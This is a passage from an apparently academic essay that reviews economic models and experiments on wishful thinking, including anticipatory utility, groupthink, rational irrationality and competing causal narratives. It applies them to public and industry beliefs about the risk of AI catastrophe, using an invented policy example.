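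Caplin and Leahy also offer a version in which people distort each new piece of evidence instead of their overall view. They combine the distorted evidence with their earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule, so they seem rational to themselves. Two people with opposite interests can then read the same ambiguous report and both become surer that they were right. If their interests stay the same, their beliefs may drift further from the evidence with each report. News about AI often comes as a series of ambiguous incidents, so beliefs about AI could drift repeatedly in this way.

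### When the stake is extinction

Because the utility gap is in the exponent, people in the model judge an outcome less likely the worse it is. Suppose θg is 1 when someone thinks about losing her job, and extinction feels ten times worse to her. If θ stays the same, she will treat a 10% risk of extinction as a risk of about 1 in 200,000. If extinction feels a hundred times worse, the factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Taken literally, the model implies that almost nobody can believe in a serious risk of extinction, and that a warning becomes harder to believe as the danger it describes gets worse.

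That is not credible, because people have sincerely expected nuclear war and the end of the world. One defence of the model is that g measures a feeling, not a number of deaths. Expecting everyone to die may feel hardly worse than expecting one's own family to die. It may even feel milder, since Loewenstein's work on dread suggests that people feel less about events that are distant or hard to imagine. But if extinction arouses little feeling, people have little reason to distort their beliefs about it, and anticipatory utility cannot explain much of their calm.

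A moderate gap would avoid both extremes. It takes a θg of about 4.7, which is large but not absurd, for someone who reads evidence for a 10% risk to believe the engineers' story, in which the risk is one in a thousand. Caplin and Leahy accept that θ may differ from case to case. It should be tiny for a coin that everyone knows to be fair, and larger where several theories fit the evidence, as they do with AI.

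The effect of the stake also depends on which penalty the economist assumes. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025), people can distort their beliefs without penalty as long as they do not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.25, someone facing a 50% risk can raise the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 62.5%, and so believe the risk is 37.5%. Someone facing a 10% risk can raise the chance of the good outcome from 90% to 100% and believe there is no risk at all. People can dismiss any risk of up to 20% like this, whatever the stake, so they dismiss a 10% chance of extinction just as they dismiss a 10% chance of a cold. In the previous model, by contrast, a higher stake makes wishful thinking worse.

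### How denial spreads through a group

People usually form beliefs about their work among colleagues who share the same hopes. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, studies a group whose members receive news about whether their joint project is worthwhile. After bad news, each member can accept it and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on, which wastes effort and may do harm.

Denial is limited by the harm that carrying on does, and it may also be limited by a member's knowledge that she tends to forget bad news. If she always forgets it, she can't infer anything from remembering none. Suppose she thought beforehand that good news was 90% likely. Whether she then receives good news or suppresses bad news, she will still think there is a 90% chance that the news was good, because she can't tell which happened. She is too optimistic after bad news and too pessimistic after good news, but right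 on average. People can be too optimistic on average only if they underestimate how much they suppress.

Whether she wants to deny bad news depends on what her colleagues' denial leads them to do. If it leads them to push on with a harmful project, the truth becomes more unpleasant, since she would have to admit both that the project is bad and that they are making it worse. That gives her more reason to join them, so denial spreads. If their denial only keeps them working on something still worth doing, the bad news is less bad for her and she can accept it more easily, so denial limits itself.

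To state the condition, let π be the chance of good news, H the value of the project after good news and L its value after bad news, where L is negative. Let k be the share of each member's payoff that depends on the others. If

(1 − π)(H − L) < k × (−L)

then, for some range of sensitivity to hope and dread, the group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, and each would sustain itself. The left side reflects the ordinary attraction of believing that the project is good. The right side is the harm that a member suffers from other people's denial and can avoid thinking about by joining in. For example, if π is 0.9, H is 2 and L is −4, the left side is 0.6. If half of each member's payoff depends on the others, the right side is 2 and the condition holds. If only a tenth does, the right side is 0.4 and it fails.

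A worse disaster can either end denial or deepen it. Taking part in the mistake does people more harm, which pushes them toward realism, but other people's denial also becomes more frightening, which pushes them toward denial. When members' fates are closely tied, the second effect can be stronger, and a group that used to face the facts may stop doing so.

Bénabou expects collective denial to be most likely with new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. AI companies fit this description fairly well. He also shows that denial tends to spread from managers to their staff, who are more tempted to ignore warnings when their manager does, because a manager's mistakes hurt the staff more than the staff's mistakes hurt the manager.

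His field evidence includes Cheng and colleagues' study of the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what their industry was telling its customers. But people who already trusted house prices may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgages.

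### What a mistake costs a voter, an employee and a minister

In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2001; not to be confused with Andrew Caplin, also an economist) treats irrational belief as something people consume. He argues that they consume so much of it in politics and religion because their mistakes there do them almost no personal harm, and he calls this rational irrationality. His chapter on it in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* opens with a passage from Descartes, who expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about matters where a mistake would seriously harm them than in a scholar's speculations.

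Some invented numbers show how much the cost of error can vary. Suppose the right safety rules would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and each person values her own survival at $10 million. Choosing the wrong rules would then cost each person $100,000 on average.

| Person | Effect of her mistake | Her own average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | 1 in 10 million chance of bringing in the wrong rules | 1 cent |
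| Employee of an AI developer | Raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million | $10 |
| Minister | Brings in the wrong rules | $100,000 |

The voter can believe whatever she likes at a cost of one cent. If everyone reasons this way, they may get the wrong rules and lose $100,000 each. But the one-cent cost does not determine which belief she will choose. Caplan's theory explains why a false belief about AI can survive, and anticipatory utility is one reason that belief might be hopeful. She might instead enjoy a gloomy belief, for instance because her friends hold it.

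A voter also relies on her beliefs when she makes private decisions. A student who wrongly expects the world to end may drop out of university and regret it for decades, while one who wrongly expects it to survive loses little by finishing her degree. A mistaken belief in catastrophe can therefore do more harm in these decisions than a mistaken belief in safety, which gives people a reason to act as if the future were safe even if they take no pleasure in hope.

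If the employee misjudges whether a system will pass next week's safety test, she will soon find out in front of her colleagues, but if she misjudges whether the industry is heading for disaster, she may not find out for years. If she decides that the danger is serious, she could immediately lose her salary, shares and friends, which is far more than $10. According to *Rational Irrationality* (2024), Pomona College's summary of Caplan's argument, people have good reason to think clearly when they decide where to work. This is convincing for wages and working hours, but less so for a catastrophe that would reach her wherever she worked. Akerlof and Dickens's worker could at least avoid the accident by choosing a safer trade.

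The minister has by far the strongest personal reason to be right, though her $100,000 share is a tiny part of the $6 trillion loss to a country of 60 million people. The catastrophe might also come after she has left office, while companies would complain about strict rules at once. Elections may weaken her incentive further. In *The Logic of Collective Belief*, Caplan argues that political competition selects politicians who sincerely share the voters' biases. A minister chosen this way would already hold those biases when she took office, so she would not have to adjust her beliefs to fit them.

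The models also make different predictions about the minister. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, she should be more realistic than the voter because her decisions matter more. In Caplin and Leahy's 2019 model, people do not count the harm that their mistaken decisions will cause, so a minister and a voter with the same θ and the same feelings about catastrophe would be equally wishful. Caplin and Leahy suggest adding a concern for future mistakes. Until someone does, their formula cannot support the argument that people are more realistic when their mistakes would do more harm.

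### Whether anyone can choose a belief

Critics of these models can object that belief is not a choice. Someone offered a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Germany could say she believed it, but she would be lying. Many philosophers agree that people cannot form beliefs simply by deciding to.

In these models, people need not bend their beliefs deliberately. Brunnermeier and Parker regard the bending as "hard-wired and subconscious", and Bénabou lets people suppress bad news knowingly or not. Their equations describe the result of habits such as remembering successes better than failures, or checking an unwelcome argument more carefully than a welcome one. Brunnermeier and Parker give the example of an author who first thinks that a paper will be easy to write, and asks herself whether this is true only when she is about to commit to presenting it. An engineer at an AI company could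 similarly reach a comforting view without choosing it directly, if she chose to look hard for flaws in alarming papers and skim the others. *Why and When Beliefs Change* (2023), a psychology paper, treats a change of belief as a comparison between what the old and new beliefs are worth to a person, where only part of that worth depends on accuracy.

A harder form of the objection is that the person must already know the true probability to find the most pleasant belief that will not lead her into serious mistakes. But she is supposed to be no longer aware of that probability. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, the worker weighs her options using the true 10% and then believes something else. Caplin and Leahy describe this as a divided self. They mention that Brunnermeier and Parker's version would make more sense if parents chose their children's beliefs. Caplin and Leahy's own model reduces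 the difficulty but does not remove it, because the penalty still depends on how far her belief is from the objective one. Crude habits seem more plausible than an exact balance. People who rely on such habits will sometimes be optimistic when it is dangerous, and sometimes be realistic when optimism would have been harmless.

### A parameter that can fit anything

Another problem is that nobody can observe θ directly, and for any objective risk and any believed risk, some value of θg, possibly negative, connects them. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use nearly the same mathematics to describe cautious people who lean toward the worst case. If θg is −1, a 10% risk becomes 23%. Caplin and Leahy think that some situations bring out wishful thinking and others bring out caution, and they leave the question of which to future research.

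The objective risk from AI is also unknown, so we can't tell from someone's estimate alone whether it is wishful, accurate or alarmist. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 4%. Under the formula, she could be a wishful thinker whose evidence supports 10% (θg = 1), an accurate judge whose evidence supports 4% (θg = 0), or an alarmist whose evidence supports 1.5% (θg = −1).

Her behaviour might not show it either. Caplin and Leahy prove that a person with distorted beliefs can make the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and a different attitude to risk, so a researcher needs to know what she believes as well as what she does. A researcher could test the formula by changing the stake while keeping the evidence and θ the same. Doubling the utility gap should then square the factor that multiplies the odds, from 0.37 to 0.14 in the earlier example. Experimenters can vary the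 stake when it is money or electric shocks, but not when it is extinction.

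## Experiments on wishful thinking

Experimenters can't put extinction at stake, but they can threaten people with an electric shock or a loss of money and test whether they become worse at noticing the danger. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, did this in five experiments with 1,714 people. Their results are the best evidence for premise 2, that people bias their beliefs toward good outcomes, though other experiments found no such tendency.

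### Failing to see a threat

The first experiment took place in a laboratory in Amsterdam. In each of 216 rounds, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and the participant said whether it leaned left or right. There was a one in three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds if the patch leaned in one of these directions, and no chance if it leaned in the other. The participant's answer had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could win a prize, so she did best to report what she saw.

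A wishful thinker tends to see the safe pattern, so she will be right more often when the pattern is safe and wrong more often when it is dangerous. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones, in percentage points. Someone who always answers "safe" scores 100, and someone who always answers "dangerous" scores −100. The experimenters kept switching which direction was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" would not affect the score.

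The other experiments ran online and used money instead of shocks. In most of them, participants started with a sum and had a one in three chance of losing part of it whenever the dangerous pattern appeared.

| Experiment | People | Task | What was at stake | Wishful thinking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Which way a patch leans | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Which way a patch leans | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
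| 3 | 426 | Which way eight patches lean overall | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Which way a patch leans | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Which way a patch leans | Winning £0.50 | about −5 |

Over the first four experiments, people identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones, a difference of 8.3 points.

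When the experimenters asked at the end what had caused the losses, 81% of people knew it wasn't their answers, and these people were about as wishful as the rest. So the wishful answers probably didn't come from a belief that answering "safe" could prevent the shock or loss. Fear probably didn't make people answer more randomly either, because then they should have done clearly better in rounds with no threat. In experiment 2 they did only 2.7 points better in those rounds than their average under threat, and in experiment 4 there was almost no difference.

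Participants also seem to have believed their answers. In experiment 1, they reported their confidence under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and their confidence leaned toward safety about as much as their answers did.

### Ambiguous evidence and larger losses

In each of the first four experiments, people were more wishful when the pattern was harder to make out. In experiment 1, wishful thinking was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest, and only the last figure was statistically significant. This fits Caplin and Leahy's view that ambiguous evidence makes wishful thinking easier.

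The size of the loss mattered much less. In experiment 2, participants were more anxious when they could lose £5 than when they could lose 10 pence, with average ratings of 4.15 and 3.39 on a five-point scale. But their wishful thinking was only 2.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Caplin and Leahy's formula predicts a much larger difference if dread is proportional to money. A loss fifty times as large would then multiply θg, the strength of wishful thinking, by fifty. Someone who leaned slightly toward "safe" with 10 pence at stake would almost never have judged a pattern dangerous with £5 at stake.

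But dread was probably not proportional to money. Anxiety rose by less than a quarter, perhaps because both losses were a fifth of what the participant started with. The estimate is also imprecise enough to allow an increase of about 6 points. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect of the stake, but not a moderate one.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it, and that clearer evidence lowers that limit. Burgh and Melo's model has a similar limit, since people in it can distort any probability by up to a fixed factor. If this is right, people should not find a warning of extinction much harder to believe than a warning of a smaller disaster if the evidence is equally clear. This is a large extrapolation from £5, but the experiment does not support the opposite prediction, that a danger becomes less believable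 as it gets worse.

### Losing money and winning it

Experiment 5 compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time the loss pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and won 50 pence each time the gain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8.

The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The second group was instead about 5 points more accurate on patterns that won them nothing. Some of them may have been hedging, since a correct "no gain" answer gave them a chance of an accuracy bonus to make up for the missing 50 pence. This reverse effect was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who would have less reason to hedge.

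This could explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, most of which offered people money to win. Engelmann and colleagues report that the economist Kai Barron (2021) found no difference in how people responded to good and bad news about their chances of winning a prize. Alexander Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in one of three tasks. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people's wishes influenced which outcome they predicted, but not how probable they said it was.

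Anticipatory utility is defined so that hope and dread are the same thing with opposite signs. But in these experiments, only the threat of something bad led people to distort what they saw. If people think about AI in the same way, they may play down its dangers without exaggerating its benefits, such as new medicines.

### Good news about other people

Everyone in these experiments had a personal stake. In the working paper *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2024) examines whether people also bias their beliefs about the welfare of others. For example, he asked participants what percentage of children with a certain type of leukaemia survive for at least five years.

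Each participant first gave a guess that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than her guess. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random: one that was always right and one that was always wrong. She then estimated how likely it was that the message came from the accurate source.

A message that more children survive than a participant guessed is good news. But she has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, so neither message gives her any information about the source. If people trust "higher" more than "lower", they must have some other reason, such as wanting it to be true.

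Participants did not trust good news more than bad news. Across 5,692 ratings from 1,521 people, they gave good news a 57.5% chance of being true on average, and bad news 57.8%. The estimate is precise enough that a bias towards good news of more than about 1 percentage point is unlikely. The method can detect biases, since participants trusted news that favoured their political party 5.3 points more than news that did not, and news that they had done well in the experiment 8.5 points more than news that they had done badly.

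People may not care about leukaemia statistics, so Thaler asked a separate group whether such good news makes people happier, and 69% thought it did. In another survey, people were split on whether others would lean toward believing good news (36%) or bad news (30%). He concludes that people don't always distort the evidence in favour of beliefs that make them happier. That is a problem for the "therefore" in premise 2, although a survey about what makes other people happy measures feelings only indirectly. A statistic about strangers may also please people only briefly, giving them little reason to deceive themselves.

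The party result may matter more for AI. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, used the same method and found politically motivated reasoning about several topics, including climate change. In a preregistered study from November 2025, in NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers*, 504 people in Britain rated 4,963 news messages and showed motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics. If the parties come to disagree about AI risk, their supporters may too, and party loyalty, rather than the pleasure of expecting a good future, would give those on one side a motive to exaggerate the danger.

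### Do people discount bad news about themselves?

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues have long argued that people discount bad news about their own lives. In their usual experiment, people estimate their chance of suffering some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate their own chance again. They tend to change their estimates more when the news is good. *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating* (Kappes and Sharot, 2018) gives the example of drivers who discount evidence that their risk of an accident is higher than they thought. Kappes and Sharot argue that people do this automatically, rather than by finding excuses such as being a careful driver.

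Critics, including Punit Shah and colleagues (2016), reply that people who update correctly can produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks that 30% of households will be burgled, but puts her own risk at 10% because her building has a guard. She then learns that the true average is 20%. A researcher who compares this with her own 10% will record it as bad news. But it is good news, because the average is lower than she thought. She should therefore lower her own estimate too, to about 6% if the guard reduces her odds by the same proportion as before. If she does, the researcher will wrongly conclude that she ignored bad news.

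In 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues, also critics, found the same lopsided updating for neutral events. People have no reason to think wishfully about such events, so the method itself can produce apparent optimism. This makes these experiments weak evidence for premise 2, though it doesn't prove that people treat good and bad news alike. Engelmann and colleagues avoid the problem because they decide which pattern is dangerous, and can compare the same person's answers to the same picture when it is a threat and when it is not.

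### People at risk of Huntington disease

Shocks and small losses are minor compared with an AI catastrophe. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey study people with far more to fear, those at risk of Huntington disease. The disease gradually destroys control of the body and mind. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, kills about 20 years later, and has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show for certain whether they did.

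The study followed 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test. Over ten years, only about 7% of those whose status was uncertain took it. Neurologists examined the participants regularly and recorded how confident they were that each had the disease. Even when a neurologist was at least 99% confident, untested people put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it.

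People who were uncertain whether they carried the gene also behaved as if they were healthy. Those who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not. The uncertain group retired at the same rate as people without the gene, although someone who took a 50% risk seriously might be expected to retire at a rate between the two. Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people choose a comforting belief and then act on it.

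There are other possible explanations. The neurologists did not tell the participants what they had found, so the participants had less information. The disease may also prevent people from noticing their own symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that damage to certain parts of the brain can cause this, and that it is different from denial or wishful thinking. Oster and colleagues reply that people with mild symptoms, who are unlikely to be so impaired, were also too optimistic. But whether they were too optimistic depends on how much mild symptoms should have raised their estimates, and Oster and colleagues later corrected their calculation of the actual risk at each level of symptoms.

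People with few symptoms put their risk at about 40% on average. This may not be optimistic, because the true risk falls below 50% as people get older without developing symptoms. The estimate is also much higher than it would be if people dismissed worse dangers more readily. Most people in the study seem to have believed that they had a substantial chance of dying from a terrible disease, so people may be able to believe in a serious risk of extinction too.

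### Which study an AI catastrophe resembles

Like the shocks and Huntington disease, an AI catastrophe would harm the person thinking about it, but it would also harm everyone else. Thaler asked only about other people, and mostly about the present or past, so his results are weak evidence about how people think about a threat to their own future. They do suggest that concern for humanity in general will not produce much wishful thinking.

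Whether someone thinks wishfully about AI may then depend on how she imagines the catastrophe. She is more like a participant waiting for a shock if she pictures her own death or her children's, and more like someone reading about leukaemia if she thinks of the catastrophe as a statistic about the human race. People who have never thought of AI as a threat to themselves may have little dread to relieve, in which case their calm would need another explanation.

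Another difference is that Engelmann and colleagues' participants waited at most eight seconds, while an AI catastrophe might be decades away. People may feel less dread over such a long wait, but they would also have years to talk themselves out of it. Engelmann and colleagues leave open how the length of the wait affects wishful thinking, and whether people would be more realistic if they could do something to prevent the harm. The treaty story offers people a way to prevent it, which could affect whether they believe the story's warning.

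There is a little evidence on climate change, a distant danger that everyone shares. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Engelmann and colleagues reported that people who were more wishful in the task were neither more nor less worried about it. Wishful thinking about shocks and losses may not carry over to global risks. Another possibility is that two effects cancelled out. The more wishful participants also tended to be more anxious about losing money, and if they are also more anxious about the climate, that anxiety could offset their wishful thinking.

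### How large the effect is, and what reduces it

The 8.3-point difference makes the bias look larger than it is, because it counts the bias twice, once as higher accuracy on safe patterns and once as lower accuracy on dangerous ones. If the two kinds of pattern were equally common, people reported danger about 46% of the time, when the correct rate was 50%.

In Caplin and Leahy's formula, lowering a 50% risk to 46% requires a θg of about 0.17. The same θg would lower a 10% risk of catastrophe to 8.6%. Even the largest effect, which was in experiment 2, would lower it only to about 7.4%. Believing the engineers' story, in which the risk is one in a thousand, would require a θg of 4.7.

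This comparison is rough because it treats the share of "dangerous" answers as a belief and includes easy patterns that left little room for wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varies too much between settings to predict what will happen elsewhere. Small distortions could add up. Someone who shaded each new report about AI by 0.17 would need fewer than 30 reports to go from 10% to 0.1%. But each round of the experiments used a new pattern, so they do not show whether distortions accumulate when people keep learning about the same question.

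Some people are consistently more wishful than others. In experiments 2 to 4, a person's wishful thinking in one half of the rounds correlated at around 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. Most people were at least a little wishful, but some consistently saw danger that was not there. An average can therefore hide a very optimistic minority and an overly pessimistic one.

Paying people more to be accurate did not reduce their wishful thinking in the first three experiments. In experiment 2, wishful thinking was 16.6 points when a correct answer could win 10 pence and 17.0 points when it could win £8. With the larger prize, wishful thinking about dangerous patterns cost the average participant about 87 pence, or roughly ten minutes' pay. People took longer when more money was at stake and said they concentrated harder. But the patch had already disappeared, so the extra effort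 did little to help them judge which way it had leaned.

In experiment 4, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. However, those who counted only sometimes also showed less wishful thinking for larger prizes than they did for smaller ones. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the comfort of a false belief against what they could lose by holding it, and that higher stakes make people more realistic only by leading them to get better evidence.

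This is evidence against Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people become more realistic as their mistakes become more costly. It also implies that the minister's responsibility will not by itself make her more realistic than the voter, though it may lead her to commission tests and question experts. That should help with questions that more work can answer, such as whether an existing AI system will give instructions for making a weapon. It will help less with whether people could control a system that nobody has built yet, because even a diligent minister may find the evidence almost as ambiguous as a voter does.

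## How hopeful causal stories compete

The experiments in the last section asked people about one fact at a time, such as which way a patch leaned. People who think about AI policy also have to decide what would make AI go well or badly. According to premise 3, they choose among causal stories by the hope each gives. Eliaz and Spiegler built a model on this assumption, and other economists have since tested parts of it.

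### A story as a diagram of causes

In the model, a story is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples is about American trade policy:

trade policy → imports from China → factory jobs

Someone who accepts this diagram sees that protectionist policies go with fewer imports and that fewer imports go with more factory jobs. She combines the two and concludes that protection creates jobs. Both correlations may be accurate, but if new technology is what really links imports to jobs, she is wrong about what protection would do.

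People in this model therefore get every number right and make mistakes only because they combine the numbers according to a false diagram, whereas people in Caplin and Leahy's 2019 model distort a probability directly.

Each story comes with a policy. A person's anticipatory utility from the pair is the chance of a good outcome she would expect under the policy if she believed the story, minus her dislike of the policy itself. The public adopts the pair with the highest anticipatory utility. Eliaz and Spiegler find this realistic for politics because a single voter loses almost nothing by being wrong.

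Past policy affects the correlations, so it also affects how hopeful each story is. In equilibrium, every story that people believe has the highest possible score given how often the country has followed each policy, and those beliefs lead the country to keep following each policy that often. Eliaz and Spiegler use this definition in both their 2018 draft and their 2020 article. The worked example below is adapted from the draft.

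### An invented debate about AI

In the original example, a country chooses between a tough and a mild policy toward a hostile regime, and the third variable is nationalism among that regime's people. This illustration uses the same numbers but a different subject.

Suppose a country repeatedly decides whether to push ahead fast with a new generation of AI or slow down. AI goes well half the time, whatever the country does. A third variable, international racing, is high only when the country pushes ahead and AI goes badly, perhaps because rivals rush to exploit the country's trouble. Racing is therefore a result of the country's choice and how AI goes, not a cause of either.

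Suppose also that the country has pushed ahead 58.6% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, the record would look like this.

| Decision | Outcome | Racing | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | Good | Low | 293 |
| Push ahead | Bad | High | 293 |
| Slow down | Good | Low | 207 |
| Slow down | Bad | Low | 207 |

Campaigners for slowing down tell this story:

pushing ahead → racing → outcome

In their account, pushing ahead provokes a race, and the race makes AI go badly. A listener who believes them sees in the record that racing is always low when the country slows down, and that AI goes well in 500 of the 707 cases where racing is low, or 71%. She concludes that slowing down gives a 71% chance of a good outcome. When the country pushes ahead, racing is low only half the time, and AI never goes well when racing is high, so she puts the chance of a good outcome at half of 71%, or 35%.

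Campaigners for pushing ahead use the same three variables but arrange them differently:

pushing ahead → outcome ← racing

In their account, rivals race or don't race for reasons of their own, and a calm period is an opportunity. A listener who believes them sees that racing is low in 707 cases out of 1,000, and takes this to be the chance of calm whatever her country does. She also sees that whenever the country pushed ahead and racing was low, AI went well, in 293 cases out of 293. When it pushed ahead and racing was high, AI always went badly. She concludes that pushing ahead gives a 71% chance of a good outcome. When the country slowed down in calm periods, AI went well only half the time, so she puts the chance from slowing down at 35%. (The record has no case of slowing down while racing is high. Eliaz and Spiegler's calculation treats the outcome there as certainly bad.)

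| | If the country pushes ahead | If it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a good outcome | 50% | 50% |
| Believer in the slow-down story | 35% | 71% |
| Believer in the push-ahead story | 71% | 35% |

### Why neither story wins

The two stories are equally hopeful only because the country has pushed ahead 58.6% of the time. Let α be that share. Racing is low in all cases except the α/2 in which the country pushed ahead and things went badly. Every good outcome falls in a period of low racing, so a believer in the slow-down story puts the chance of success from slowing down at

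0.5 / (1 − α/2) = 1/(2 − α)

A believer in the push-ahead story puts the chance of success from pushing ahead at the frequency of low racing, which is

1 − α/2 = (2 − α)/2

The two are equal when (2 − α)² = 2, so α = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

If the country had pushed ahead 80% of the time instead, the slow-down story would offer an 83% chance of success and the push-ahead story only 60%. The public would adopt the slow-down story, and the country would push ahead less. If the country had pushed ahead only 30% of the time, the slow-down story would offer 59% and the push-ahead story 85%, so the public would adopt the push-ahead story. Each story becomes less attractive the more often the country acts on it, so neither can fully replace the other.

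A policy in the model is the share of time the country spends pushing ahead. If policy made no difference, people would choose to push ahead half the time, and they dislike policies far from that. Suppose they dislike always or never pushing ahead as much as a 12.5-percentage-point drop in the chance of success. Then people who believe the push-ahead story want to push ahead 85% of the time, and people who believe the slow-down story want to push ahead 15% of the time. Each group expects about a 66% chance that AI will go well under its own policy. For the country to push ahead 58.6% of the time overall, the push-ahead story has to prevail 62% of the time.

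This can mean that 62% of the public believes the push-ahead story at any moment, or that the whole public believes it 62% of the time. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer the second reading, in which opinion swings between the two stories over the years.

Beliefs about Covid-19 followed a somewhat similar pattern. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) use masks as an example. If everyone wears a mask and cases are low, the story that masks do nothing is attractive because it implies that people could take them off without harm. If nobody wears one and cases are high, the story that masks work is the hopeful one. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) reports that people switched back and forth between believing that precautions reduce infection and believing that they don't. Standard theories of learning do not easily explain these switches, which followed changes in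 how dangerous the virus seemed and followed exposure to conflicting information. A version of Eliaz and Spiegler's model, calibrated to the data, offers one explanation, but people may also have switched because they came to trust different sources.

### Two hopeful camps, and little room for fatalism

In the AI illustration, both camps are too optimistic about their own policy, but they are not generally optimistic about AI. Pushing ahead, which the country does more often than not, leads to a bad outcome 50% of the time. Someone in the slow-down camp thinks the figure is 65%. Someone in the push-ahead camp thinks it is 29%, but she also thinks that slowing down is much more dangerous than it is. So a love of hope leads people to disagree about which policy is more dangerous, and some of them overstate the danger of fast AI development.

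The country ends up pushing ahead slightly more than half the time because the push-ahead camp is too hopeful about the country's current mixture of policies as well as its own proposal. It puts the chance of success under that mixture at 56%, while the slow-down camp correctly puts it at 50%. If the real debate worked like this, hope would give advocates of speed a small advantage.

The true story does worse. In this invented world, policy makes no difference, so the truth is fatalistic. Someone who believes it expects success 50% of the time and has no reason to give up her preferred policy, so her score is 50. Believers in either of the other stories expect about 66%, lose about 6 points because they dislike going so far from half and half, and score 59. (Eliaz and Spiegler assume that policy is useless because this makes it easy to see how stories mislead. Their model is no evidence that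 AI policy is useless.)

The slow-down story can still win support despite this disadvantage. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that the public may be less likely to accept a story that misdescribes the present, since people can check it against what they see. If that rules out the push-ahead story and nothing replaces it, the slow-down story still can't win completely, because it loses its appeal as the country slows down. The slow-down story and the truth then each prevail half the time.

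Fatalism disappears again if storytellers have more variables to choose from. Suppose another variable, such as dependence on foreign technology, is high only when the country slows down and things go badly. Campaigners for speed can then argue that slowing down leads to dependence and dependence to disaster, without misdescribing the present. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that when stories can mislead in both directions, exactly two policies keep supporters, one on each side of the policy that people would choose if they knew the truth. If everyone agreed on that policy, a small move away from it would do almost no harm, and someone could always find a story in which it would help.

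A reassuring story, in which the danger is small whatever anyone does, fares no better than fatalism in this model. The public knows from the record that AI goes well half the time, so anyone who believes policy has no effect must put the chance of success at 50%, not 99.9%. But the real debate has no such record of AI catastrophe to contradict the engineers' story, which puts the risk at one in a thousand. The model's prediction that hopeful people will divide into two worried camps depends on having one. Without it, the engineers' story could be as hopeful as either camp's and require less of its believers.

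### Each story's evidence refutes the other

In the slow-down story, pushing ahead affects the outcome only through racing. If that were true, AI should go equally well in periods with the same level of racing, whether or not the country pushed ahead. But when racing was low, AI went well every time the country pushed ahead and only half the time when it slowed down. Campaigners for speed cite these figures.

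Campaigners for slowing down point out that racing was high in half the cases in which the country pushed ahead and in none of those in which it slowed down. This contradicts the push-ahead story, in which racing is unrelated to what the country does. Anyone who listened carefully to both sides would have enough evidence to reject both stories.

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that each listener looks only at the figures that matter in the story she is considering. They add that even someone who noticed that one side's figures contradicted the other side's story might conclude that all stories are wrong and keep the one that makes her feel better. The two sides can also avoid the conflict by using different variables. If one side talks about racing and the other about dependence on foreign technology, neither side's figures need contradict the other's story.

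### Whether causal stories change what people do

The first half of the theory is that a false diagram can mislead people who have accurate data. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans online and 103 participants in a London laboratory. They showed people small tables listing a choice (blue or green), an outcome (on or off) and a third variable, shown as a symbol. In the main table, blue and green led to "on" equally often. The symbol was a triangle only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on, so the third variable was a result of both, like racing in the AI illustration.

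Each participant decided how often to choose blue. She earned a dollar if the outcome was on, and lost more the further she moved from an even split, up to about 17 cents at the extremes. This is the payoff rule in Eliaz and Spiegler's model. Someone who simply counted the rows would have chosen blue half the time.

Participants then received advice that pointed out a true pattern in the table. One piece of advice suggested a chain, in which blue leads to the triangle and the triangle leads to "on", and recommended choosing blue more often. Another suggested that the choice and the symbol affect the outcome separately, as in the push-ahead story, and recommended green.

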